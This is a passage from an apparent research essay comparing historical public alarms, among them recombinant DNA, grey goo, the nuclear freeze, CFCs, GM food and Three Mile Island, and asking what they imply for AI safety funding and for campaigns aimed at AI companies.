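The scientists who observed the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research gave up less than campaigners asked of AI companies in 2023. The moratorium covered a narrow set of experiments, most of the scientists relied on grants, and companies had barely entered the field. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique only in November 1974, and Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, was founded in 1976.

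The public became directly involved in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a special laboratory for the research. A local weekly newspaper published an exposé, and residents packed two city council hearings in the summer of 1976, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments requiring the two highest levels of physical containment. It later extended the moratorium by three months and asked a group of citizens to recommend a policy, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. The group recommended letting the research continue with extra safeguards. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reported that the council adopted the group's proposals in February 1977.

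In Cambridge, public attention strengthened the scientists' precautions but reduced their control over them. The National Institutes of Health had issued guidelines in June 1976, but these bound only institutions that took its money. The Cambridge City Council (1977) made the guidelines local law and added requirements, such as a written manual of procedures. Scientists had not achieved this by themselves. However, they lost up to six months of work on the riskier experiments, and people outside science decided when they could resume.

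Some scientists thought the warning was not worth these consequences. James Watson came to regret signing the 1974 letter. Congress considered several bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978 but passed none. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) describes Berg as reluctant to say whether he regretted speaking out, given the outcry and threats of regulation that followed. A scientist who remembers this might share the next warning only with colleagues.

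By the mid-1980s the rules were much looser. The National Institutes of Health began relaxing its guidelines in 1978 because the accidents people had feared were not happening, and within a few years it had exempted most experiments. Universities kept the biosafety committees that reviewed riskier work. The Cambridge citizens' board stopped meeting in 1977, but the council revived it in 1980 to study commercial manufacturing with the technique (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*).

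The scare had less lasting effect on safety research. The government paid for some experiments on the danger. In the best known, scientists put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, exposed mice to the bacteria and found them far less infectious than the virus. Results like this removed the main reason to pay for more. Asilomar therefore produced lasting rules, and people to administer them, but no large field of research on catastrophic laboratory accidents. AI researchers have no equally direct test for loss of control, so an experiment is less likely to settle the question and cause AI safety research to shrink.

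### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology is the engineering of matter at scales of about 1 to 100 nanometres. A sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler warned that tiny machines could copy themselves from whatever was around them until they had consumed all life, a danger that became known as "grey goo". The idea reached a much larger public after Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned about it in *Wired* in 2000. Michael Crichton published *Prey*, a thriller about a deadly swarm of such machines, in 2002, and reports that Prince Charles was worried made headlines in Britain the next year.

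The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate. Their July 2004 report discussed self-replicating machines in an annex and considered them too remote to need regulation. It concentrated on manufactured nanoparticles, which companies were already putting into sunscreens and workers might inhale. It recommended a new research centre on the particles' toxicity, but the government declined to set one up. Drexler himself argued that year that nanotechnology did not need self-replicating machines and that engineers could easily avoid building them.

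According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, the US Congress addressed environmental, health and safety concerns in a 2003 law on nanotechnology research. The law also called for a one-time study of responsible development, whose subjects included the original worry, self-replicating machines. Work on the safety of nanoparticles received annual funding through the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which has coordinated federal spending on the technology since 2001.

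| Budget year | Share of the initiative's budget | What the share covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 3.7% | Environmental, health and safety research |
| About 2011–13 | About 5% | Environmental, health and safety research |
| 2024 | 2.4% | "Responsible development", a somewhat broader category |
| 2025 (estimate) | 2.3% | "Responsible development" |
| 2026 (request) | 1.1% | "Responsible development" |

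According to EHS Today's *Official*, the 2006 share comes from a National Research Council committee, which complained that it was too low. The committee wanted faster safety research so that nanotechnology could realise its potential, not because it feared a catastrophe.

The 5% is inferred from running totals. With the 2010 budget, the National Nanotechnology Initiative put its safety spending since 2005 at over $350 million and all its spending since 2001 at almost $12 billion. Its *NNI Budget* page for 2013 gives nearly $650 million and almost $18 billion. The safety total therefore grew by about $300 million, which is 5% of the roughly $6 billion growth in the overall total.

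About a decade after the scare, safety had a larger share of the budget than in 2006, but it has since lost more than half of that share. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026) gives the figures from 2024 on. It also reports that the White House asked to cut nanotechnology spending by 32% and spending on responsible development by 68%. The request would have eliminated the $8 million for the institute that studies dangers to workers. Congress need not grant the request, but it shows which part of the budget officials thought they could most easily do without.

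Most of the safety money goes to agencies that deal with health and pollution. In 2024 the health department's agencies had $31.2 million of the $53.9 million for responsible development, and the Environmental Protection Agency had $4.3 million. The budget has no category for self-replicating machines.

It was reasonable to give nanoparticles priority, because toxicologists could feed them to animals and measure the results, whereas nobody had a self-replicating machine to test. But officials and companies also had a motive to discuss particles instead of grey goo. Grey goo made all of nanotechnology look dangerous, while a manufacturer can fix or replace a toxic particle. Research on the particles might well have received the same money without the grey goo scare, because products containing them were reaching shops at about the same time.

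AI safety could similarly lose funding to research on chatbots and children. The comparison is imperfect because grey goo has only ever been hypothetical, while AI agents have already broken into companies.

### Nuclear arms

The best funding records come from the campaign for a nuclear freeze. In 1979 Randall Forsberg, an American arms researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Wittner describes how fast the idea spread in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. Nearly a million people joined a rally in New York in June 1982, and the freeze won referendums that year in nine of the ten states that held them. Support averaged 72% in five polls in 1983. Media coverage then fell rapidly, and in 1987 the campaign merged with an older peace group.

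Foundation money rose at the same time. In 1986 The Christian Science Monitor's *Grants grow, but most schools pay for peace studies themselves* reported that at least 74 foundations were supporting work to prevent war. Their grants had more than tripled in two years, to $52 million in 1984.

The freeze campaign may not deserve much of the credit. Members of the Reagan administration had talked about "limited" nuclear war, which frightened the public and also alarmed donors directly. One foundation officer told the newspaper that the talk was very alarming "for people who understand what nuclear weapons are about". Individual leaders mattered too. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (2012), one of the main funders, dates its programme on avoiding nuclear war to 1983, the year after David Hamburg became its president. The MacArthur Foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful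 World* traces the foundation's 1984 programme largely to the interest of Jerome Wiesner, a board member who had advised President Kennedy on science. The rallies may have helped Hamburg and Wiesner win over their boards, but both men would have known about the danger without the rallies.

Some of the money came before the public attention. In 1973 the Ford Foundation set aside $4.5 million for university research on arms control, after its president and a Harvard chemist worried that nobody would replace an ageing generation of experts. The Harvard centre it funded hosted more than 400 fellows in about 25 years. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Give Peace a Grant*, which is hostile to the nuclear freeze, reports that Ford and two Rockefeller funds also spent about $7 million building up anti-nuclear groups between 1974 and 1982. To that extent, donors helped to create the public attention.

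Activists received little of the new money. A survey cited by the Christian Science Monitor found that almost three-quarters of it went to policy experts, and an officer of the Sloan Foundation said, "We don't consider ourselves part of the peace movement." The Peace Development Fund, which supported local projects, quadrupled its giving between 1982 and 1984, but its grants were usually under $5,000. Joan Kroc, heiress to the McDonald's fortune, took up disarmament in the 1980s and gave the University of Notre Dame $6 million for a peace institute, as much as 1,200 grants of $5,000. If publicity about nuclear war persuaded her to give, it probably raised more from her than from thousands of ordinary donors.

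Ten years after the rally, many of the smaller groups were gone or struggling. Colwell and Bond (1994) surveyed 411 groups in 1988 for *American Peace Movement Organizations*. By 1992, 57 of them had closed or stopped working on peace and another 33 had apparently closed, a total of 22%. Median annual spending fell from $6,250 to $2,800 among the smaller groups and rose from $85,000 to $110,700 among the larger ones. The 1992 spending figures come only from groups that survived and replied, and inflation explains much of the increase. Still, the contrast fits McCarthy and Zald's view that established organisations do best once enthusiasm fades.

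Foundation money lasted longer than the news coverage. MacArthur's programme gave away $133 million in its first seven years. In January 1988, Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that it was still making grants, with 65 announced that month worth more than $13 million. Most of the big foundations cut back only after the Cold War ended. This suggests that donors were responding more to their own judgement of the danger than to the news. It also fits Downs's issue-attention cycle, in which programmes founded at a peak of concern outlast that peak.

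The later figures need care because they count different things.

| Year | Giving per year | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Less than $18 million | Preventing war |
| 1984 | $52 million | Preventing war |
| 2008–09 | $129 million | All peace and security work |
| 2008–09 | $38 million | Controlling weapons, mainly nuclear |
| 2016 | $45.9 million | Nuclear issues |
| 2017 | $72.9 million | Nuclear issues |
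| 2018 | $83.7 million | Nuclear issues |
| 2019 | $49.8 million | Nuclear issues |
| 2020 | $33.5 million | Nuclear issues |
| 2021 | $27.2 million | Nuclear issues |

The amounts for 2008–09 are averages from the Peace and Security Funders Group's *Peace and Security Grantmaking by U.S. Foundations, 2008–2009* (2010). After inflation, $52 million in 1984 was worth about $108 million in 2008, so foundations were giving somewhat more to peace work overall than at the height of the freeze. But only 29% of the 2008–09 money went to controlling weapons. Donors had moved much of their funding to work on civil wars and regional conflicts. Ford announced in 2009 that it was leaving the field.

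The amounts from 2016 on appear in *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a forecasting question that draws on a database of grants. Annual totals fluctuate because foundations often record a multi-year grant in a single year, and the last two years' totals may be too low if some funders reported late.

The MacArthur Foundation made nearly 2,000 nuclear grants worth about $550 million over four decades, including roughly $100 million between 2015 and 2020, according to its *Nuclear Challenges*. In 2021 it announced that it would leave the field after a last round of grants ending in 2023, because a review had concluded that it would not reach its ambitious goals in time. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) estimated that MacArthur had been providing about $15 million of the $47 million that private donors gave each year. MacArthur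 put its share higher, at around 45%.

Then, in February 2022, Russia invaded Ukraine and threatened to use nuclear weapons. Nuclear war was back on front pages around the world, and MacArthur still left on schedule. It had decided to leave before the invasion, so this doesn't show that publicity never affects large donors. But the foundation had billions of dollars and could have reversed that decision, and it didn't do so during nearly two years of alarming news.

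New donors replaced some of the money. Longview Philanthropy, which also funds AI safety, expected to give about $10 million a year, and Toma put the remaining gap at only about $5 million. She was more worried about people, and predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down* reports that grantees thought the nuclear field faced the worst problems of the fields MacArthur was leaving, partly because so few others funded it. In April 2025 a group of funders that included Carnegie and Longview started a joint fund with $10.2 million to spend over two years, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025). Carnegie is now the largest funder. It has given about $180 million since 1983, a third of MacArthur's total, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million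 in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026).

AI safety is at least as exposed, since Coefficient Giving is expected to provide more than half of the field's funding in 2026. If Coefficient stopped funding the field, heavy news coverage of AI would replace little of that money.

### Patterns that appear in more than one case

In both biology and nuclear arms control, insiders acted before the public did. Berg's colleagues stopped their experiments months before the alarming headlines, and the Ford Foundation paid for arms control centres nine years before the New York rally. These people knew the subject and one another, so they did not need to learn of the danger from newspapers. AI safety's early donors and researchers were in much the same position.

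When money followed a scare, it went mainly to people who already had methods and credentials. In nanotechnology it went to toxicologists, and in nuclear arms most of it went to policy scholars. Myers found that scientists need a great deal of money to move far from their earlier work, which helps explain this pattern. Publicity about losing control of AI may therefore lead to funding for whatever related research is easiest to start, unless a funder insists on something harder.

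Public attention had effects that outlasted it by at least ten years in Cambridge and probably in nanotechnology, though it is hard to say how much of the nanotechnology money would have come anyway. In both cases, the lasting effects had a legal or administrative basis, such as a city ordinance or a line in a federal budget. Private nuclear funding lasted even longer, but it depended on a few boards that were free to stop providing it.

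How long the precautions and the money lasted seems to have depended more on experts' judgement of the danger than on news coverage. The National Institutes of Health loosened its rules as time passed without the feared accidents, and foundations cut nuclear grants when the Cold War ended, years after the freeze movement had left the news. The MacArthur Foundation's exit from nuclear funding is an exception, because the danger was rising when its last grants ran out.

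### The problem with remembered cases

People remember these three warnings partly because they were famous, which makes them a biased sample. Suppose scientists gave 100 warnings in one decade and newspapers covered half of them heavily. Ten of the 50 famous warnings led to a lasting research programme, and so did ten of the 50 obscure ones, which means publicity made no difference. Forty years later, people mostly remember the ten warnings that had both big headlines and a surviving institution to commemorate them. A historian who studied only those ten would find that publicity came before every lasting programme.

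Such a sample leaves out cases like the Ford Foundation's 1973 arms control grants, which trained hundreds of specialists without a public campaign. A history that began with the nuclear freeze campaign would miss them.

The bias can also run the other way. If a warning leads to precautions and nothing bad happens, people may forget the warning or decide it was foolish. Nobody can be sure how much of recombinant DNA's safety record is due to the precautions and how much is due to the experiments being fairly safe all along.

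The people who tell these stories have their own reasons for choosing them. MacArthur wrote the account of its own nuclear grants, and Wittner offers the freeze as a lesson in what popular pressure can achieve. AI researchers are especially fond of Asilomar, where the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI in 2017. An AI safety advocate looking for a precedent will more readily think of the moratorium that everyone obeyed than of an appeal that scientists ignored.

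In a fairer test, researchers would choose the warnings before looking at what became of them. They could list every technological danger raised before a US Senate committee in 1975, add those raised only in scientific journals that year, and trace the grants, jobs and rules that followed each one until 1985. Recombinant DNA would be on the list, with the same weight as warnings that have since been forgotten.

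## Earlier campaigns aimed at companies

Campaigns over aerosol sprays, genetically modified food and nuclear power put pressure on companies more than on scientists. Like the warnings about DNA and nanotechnology, these cases are famous, so they are better evidence of how public pressure works than of how often it succeeds.

| | Publicity | First major company action | Government action |
|---|---|---|---|
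| CFCs in American sprays | 1974 | Johnson Wax drops them, June 1975 | Federal ban, from October 1978 |
| CFCs in other products | 1985–86 | DuPont supports limits, September 1986 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 |
| GM food in Britain | 1996, and much more from August 1998 | Iceland supermarkets drop it, March 1998 | EU approvals stop after October 1998 |
| American nuclear power | Accident in March 1979 | Industry founds an inspection body, December 1979 | Emergency orders within weeks, wider rules from 1980 |

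### Aerosol sprays and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used to cool refrigerators and to push hairspray and deodorant out of cans. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) reports that the two chemists called for a boycott and a ban at a press conference. The chemists warned that losing a tenth of the ozone could cause as many as 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States.

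On 17 June 1975 Johnson Wax, the country's fifth-largest maker of aerosol sprays, announced that it had stopped using CFCs. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone, and no federal law required the change. According to the company's own account, SC Johnson's *Taking CFCs Out of Aerosols*, it bought full-page newspaper advertisements and planned to label its cans as CFC-free, which would let shoppers avoid CFCs without giving up sprays.

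Worldwide use of CFCs had been growing by about 10% a year, but it fell by about 15% between 1974 and 1975. Resources' *Aerosol sprays timing the phaseout* attributes the fall to bad publicity and says it occurred entirely in the United States. The recession of those years is a weaker explanation, because it also hit Europe and Japan.

American aerosols released 511 million pounds of CFCs in 1973 and about 300 million in 1977, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978). Emissions therefore fell by about 40% before the ban began. Hoffmann and Klauder's *Fluorocarbons*, the Food and Drug Administration's study of the ban's likely effects, attributes the fall to public concern and to companies' advertising of alternatives. But federal agencies had announced in October 1976 that they would phase out most CFC sprays, so some companies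 probably switched in 1977 because they would soon have to. The fall in 1975 is better evidence for the effect of publicity because it came before that announcement.

Andersen and colleagues write that almost every American company had switched before the 1978 ban. The 300 million pounds released in 1977 suggest that many had not switched by then, and that the law caused much of the remaining change.

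Johnson Wax could give up CFCs easily because the replacements, propane and isobutane, were among the cheapest gases available. The company says the change eventually saved it millions of dollars, so in Baron and Diermeier's model even mild pressure could have been enough. But propane and isobutane burn easily, and the company abandoned its British antiperspirant business, which led the market. Some manufacturers had begun replacing CFCs before 1974, so part of the shift would probably have happened without any publicity.

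### Why DuPont held out until the 1980s

DuPont owned more than half of America's capacity to make CFCs. It promised to stop production if credible research revealed a significant threat to health or the environment. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that DuPont meanwhile lobbied for a delay of two to three years. The company also sold CFCs for refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and cleaning electronics, and had no cheap replacement for those uses.

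Public interest faded once the government dealt with sprays, as Downs would have predicted. When the Environmental Protection Agency proposed wider restrictions in 1980, DuPont helped organise an industry group against them. New scientific reports then lowered the estimates of ozone loss, and DuPont stopped funding its research on alternatives. By the mid-1980s, growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the earlier fall in CFC use.

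In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. DuPont announced its support for international limits in September 1986, and a year later 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut CFC production. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere. Within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Its CFC sales were $600 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

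DuPont said it had followed the science, and the timing of the 1988 decision supports that. Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on profit. DuPont earned little from the two main CFCs and expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, with fewer competitors. Customers would pay those prices only if governments restricted CFCs, so DuPont had a reason to want regulation.

The publicity of the 1970s helped make CFCs unprofitable. When aerosol sales collapsed, American producers had more factories than they needed and could not raise their prices. The campaign therefore made it easier for DuPont to give up CFCs a decade later, long after most coverage of sprays had ended. DuPont's conduct in 1980 did not yet show this effect.

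American producers also lost an estimated 20% of the world market by moving first, because European governments rejected a similar ban. Most European consumer sprays contained CFCs until 1989, according to FEA (2016), the European aerosol industry's federation. Andersen and colleagues note that European companies denied that alternatives were available even though European sprays sold in the United States were free of CFCs. DuPont backed the Montreal Protocol only after American officials assured it that European producers would not gain an advantage.

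### Genetically modified food in Europe

Companies make genetically modified (GM) crops by altering a plant's DNA directly, for instance so that it survives a weedkiller. In 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling purée made from GM tomatoes, clearly labelled and at a low price. Shoppers bought more than 1.8 million cans in about three years, so they were not hostile to GM food at first.

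Later in 1996 American exporters began shipping GM soya to Europe mixed with ordinary soya. Soya was in a large share of processed food, and shoppers could not tell which products contained the GM kind. Trust in food regulators was low because the British government had just admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people. In August 1998 the scientist Arpad Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats. The Royal Society judged his experiment flawed the next year, but by then GM food was front-page news.

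Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, announced in March 1998 that it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products. Sainsbury's, Marks & Spencer, Tesco and large food manufacturers followed in 1999.

In *Fighting for the Future of Food* (2010), Schurman and Munro attribute the campaign's success partly to the structure of the food industry. Monsanto, the main developer of GM crops, sold seed to farmers, so it was much less vulnerable to British shoppers than supermarkets were. A few chains sold most of the country's groceries, many under their own brands, and they competed for customers who could easily shop elsewhere. They also gained almost nothing from GM ingredients and were powerful enough to make suppliers remove them. Campaigners could therefore cut off Monsanto's market by putting pressure on supermarkets, without having to persuade Monsanto.

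The supermarkets' policy lasted for years. In June 2003 their trade body, which represented 90% of high-street shops, told the prime minister that GM food was not commercially viable in Britain, according to Townsend (2003). The next month, *Shops 'unlikely to stock GM food'* (Morris, 2003) reported that supermarket bosses saw hardly any change in shoppers' attitudes. But by 2015 the five biggest chains listed about 60 products with GM ingredients, mostly imports, according to The Conversation's *Whatever happened to bans on GM produce in British supermarkets*.

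Supermarkets gave way on animal feed much sooner. The campaigner O'Neill complains that GM soya and maize dominate the British market for non-organic feed. European law requires a label on GM food but not on meat, milk or eggs from animals that ate GM feed, so shoppers could not see which supermarkets sold these products and punish them for it.

Governments acted at about the same time as the shops. The European Union approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004. In June 1999 five member states, including France and Italy, declared that they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. People called the halt a de facto moratorium because no law had created it. The supermarket chain Iceland acted before approvals stopped and most other chains acted afterwards, so neither the shops nor the governments were simply following the other.

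The campaign and the moratorium reduced research on new crops. Applications for field trials in the EU fell by about three-quarters between 1998 and 2001, and many companies said in a European Commission survey that they had cancelled GM projects. In 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina, citing a lack of public acceptance in Europe. Safety research did better, with the EU spending about €200 million over roughly a decade on 50 projects, many of them on the safety of GM organisms. Public alarm gave officials a reason to pay for such work, though some of the projects would probably have received money anyway.

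The fear that GM food would make people ill has not come true. A 2016 review by a committee of the US National Academies found no sign that food from existing GM crops was riskier to eat than other food. Some environmental worries were better founded. British field trials found fewer weeds and insects in GM beet and oilseed rape than in the ordinary crops, because of the weedkillers farmers used on them, and weeds that resist weedkillers have become a serious problem for farmers elsewhere. How readily companies yield is a poor guide to how dangerous their products are, since they gave in over GM food, whose main feared harm did not appear, while DuPont resisted over CFCs, whose harm was real.

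### Nuclear inspections after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but the accident dominated the news for days. By December, American electricity companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced plant operators to inspect its members' reactors.

No law or presidential order created INPO, and the plants pay for it themselves. The commentator Devanney says membership is voluntary only in theory, because a plant that refused to join could hardly get insurance. He thinks companies accepted the inspections because of the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law that made every reactor owner help pay for a serious accident at any reactor.

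This can only be part of the explanation, because in 1979 an owner owed at most $5 million per reactor for each accident, far less than the cost of a plant. Companies had more to fear from regulators and voters. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission temporarily shut other reactors of the same design and held up new operating licences for months, and another accident might have closed the whole industry.

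Suppose that 50 companies each run one reactor, and that any accident costs every one of them $200 million. A company can save $10 million by neglecting training, which raises the chance of an accident at its plant by one percentage point. It does so because this adds only $2 million to its own expected loss. But if all 50 neglect training, each saves $10 million and adds about $100 million to its expected loss. Every company is better off if someone inspects them all, even though each would prefer not to be inspected itself.

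Rees concluded in *Hostages of Each Other*, based on more than a hundred interviews, that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) was a powerful force for change in an industry whose safety practices had been appalling. But INPO's separate effect is hard to measure, because regulators tightened their own rules at the same time and no comparable group of American plants went without INPO.

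INPO also needed a regulator's backing. It had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty, and the company's leaders left the following year. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits the industry's safety culture to protesters, who had learned enough engineering to identify each plant's faults. In *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, the watchdog group POGO doubts that the improvement went far enough and accuses the regulator of letting serious problems fester for nearly twenty years.

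### Why fewer students chose nuclear engineering

ORISE's *Nuclear Engineering Enrollments & Degrees Survey Data* (2017) shows that far fewer Americans studied nuclear engineering in the decades after the accident.

| | Peak | Lowest point | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students enrolled (third- and fourth-year undergraduates and all graduates) | 3,900 (1975) | 1,215 (2000) | 69% |
| Bachelor's degrees | 865 (1978) | 120 (2001) | 86% |
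| Master's degrees | 550 (1977) | 130 (2002) | 76% |
| Doctorates | 180 (1970) | 65 (2002) | 64% |

Every peak came before March 1979, so the accident did not start the decline. Students already had a good reason to choose other fields, because electricity companies were ordering fewer reactors. The companies later cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978.

The accident may still have made the decline steeper. The 1990 National Academies report *The Status of U.S. Nuclear Engineering Education* says that the accident and the bad publicity "apparently" led many prospective students to choose other careers. The number of master's degrees fell by about a third in 1979–80, but many of the people due to graduate then had enrolled before the accident, so it could have reduced their number only by making some of them leave.

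Undergraduates who chose their subject after the accident would have graduated from about 1982. Universities expected to award only about 400 bachelor's degrees a year in 1988 and 1989, less than half the 1978 total. People in the field called one group of graduates the "Chernobyl Class" because so few students had chosen the subject after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986. Doctorates held steady at about 100 a year through the decade. Alarm may put off people choosing a subject more than those already committed to it.

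The fall in nuclear enrolment during the 1990s is hard to attribute to public alarm. The Scientist's *Undergraduate Enrollment Drop Threatens Nuclear Science* reports that undergraduate enrolment fell from 2,095 in 1977 to 1,001 in 1991. By 2000 it had more than halved again, to 460, although there was no accident on the scale of Chernobyl in those years. Numbers recovered after 2001, as IEEE Spectrum's *Core Studies Make Comeback* had predicted on the basis of a better job outlook.

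Nuclear engineering kept attracting American students after the meltdowns at Fukushima, Japan, in March 2011. Universities awarded 524 bachelor's degrees in the field that year and 652 in 2015, when students who started just after the accident were graduating, according to ORISE. Enrolment of older undergraduates did fall by about a fifth between 2012 and 2015, but cheap natural gas was also making nuclear plants unprofitable. Alarm about the accident seems to have deterred some students, though fewer than the lack of jobs did.

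A temporary drop in student numbers can leave a field short of teachers for years. Because enrolment fell, nuclear engineering departments hired few young staff, and by 1987 their professors were 55 on average, compared with 47 across all engineering. The National Academies committee estimated that training a replacement from scratch would take eight to ten years. Its survey found that mainly the older professors were interested in reactor safety research, though younger ones may have done similar work under other names.

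AI safety differs because people frightened by AI can respond by joining the field, and applications to its training programmes have been growing quickly. But the field depends on people who know machine learning. If alarm made machine learning look disreputable, AI safety could lose recruits long before anyone noticed, as nuclear plants lost people who would have kept them safe.

### How closely AI companies resemble these ones

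AI companies have cheap substitutes for some things the public objects to, but not for frontier models. xAI could disable one kind of image editing, much as Johnson Wax could change propellants. To address loss of control in the same way, companies would need a method of training models that are just as capable, cost about the same and stay reliably under human control. If researchers found one, publicity would be more effective because companies could give in at little cost. DuPont dropped its research on substitutes when the pressure eased, so philanthropists have a reason to fund this work instead of relying on companies.

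Consumers also have more to lose from rejecting AI than from rejecting GM soya, which offered shoppers no obvious benefit. A person who stops using a chatbot at work gives up something useful. The nearest counterparts to supermarkets are the banks, schools and software companies that put AI models into their own services. They have reputations to protect and can choose among several suppliers, but switching would not protect anyone from loss of control, because no supplier of frontier models has eliminated that risk. Many of these models will also work behind the scenes, where customers are as unlikely to notice them as shoppers are to notice what a chicken was fed.

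The comparison with electricity companies is closer, though still incomplete, when it comes to shared punishment. An accident worse than the break-in at Hugging Face could bring restrictions on every AI developer, which gives each one a reason to want the others inspected. But most American electricity companies in 1979 had regional monopolies, so they could share their mistakes without losing customers. An AI company may lose business to a rival if it reveals a weakness, and may gain customers if a rival has an accident. Governments could strengthen developers' shared interest in safety by making all frontier developers contribute to the damages when one causes a disaster.

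Foreign competition is a greater obstacle to campaigns aimed at AI companies than it was to the campaign against CFCs. CFCs were expensive to transport relative to their price, so companies made them near their customers, and European producers could not easily supply American factories. A business can switch to a foreign AI model over the internet in an afternoon.

DuPont protected itself by supporting a treaty that bound its competitors too. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* want international action for much the same reason. Agreement on CFCs was easier because the world had fewer than half a dozen major producers, and frontier AI companies are also few. But the big chemical companies expected the treaty to increase their profits, while an AI company that agreed to slow down would usually expect to make less money.
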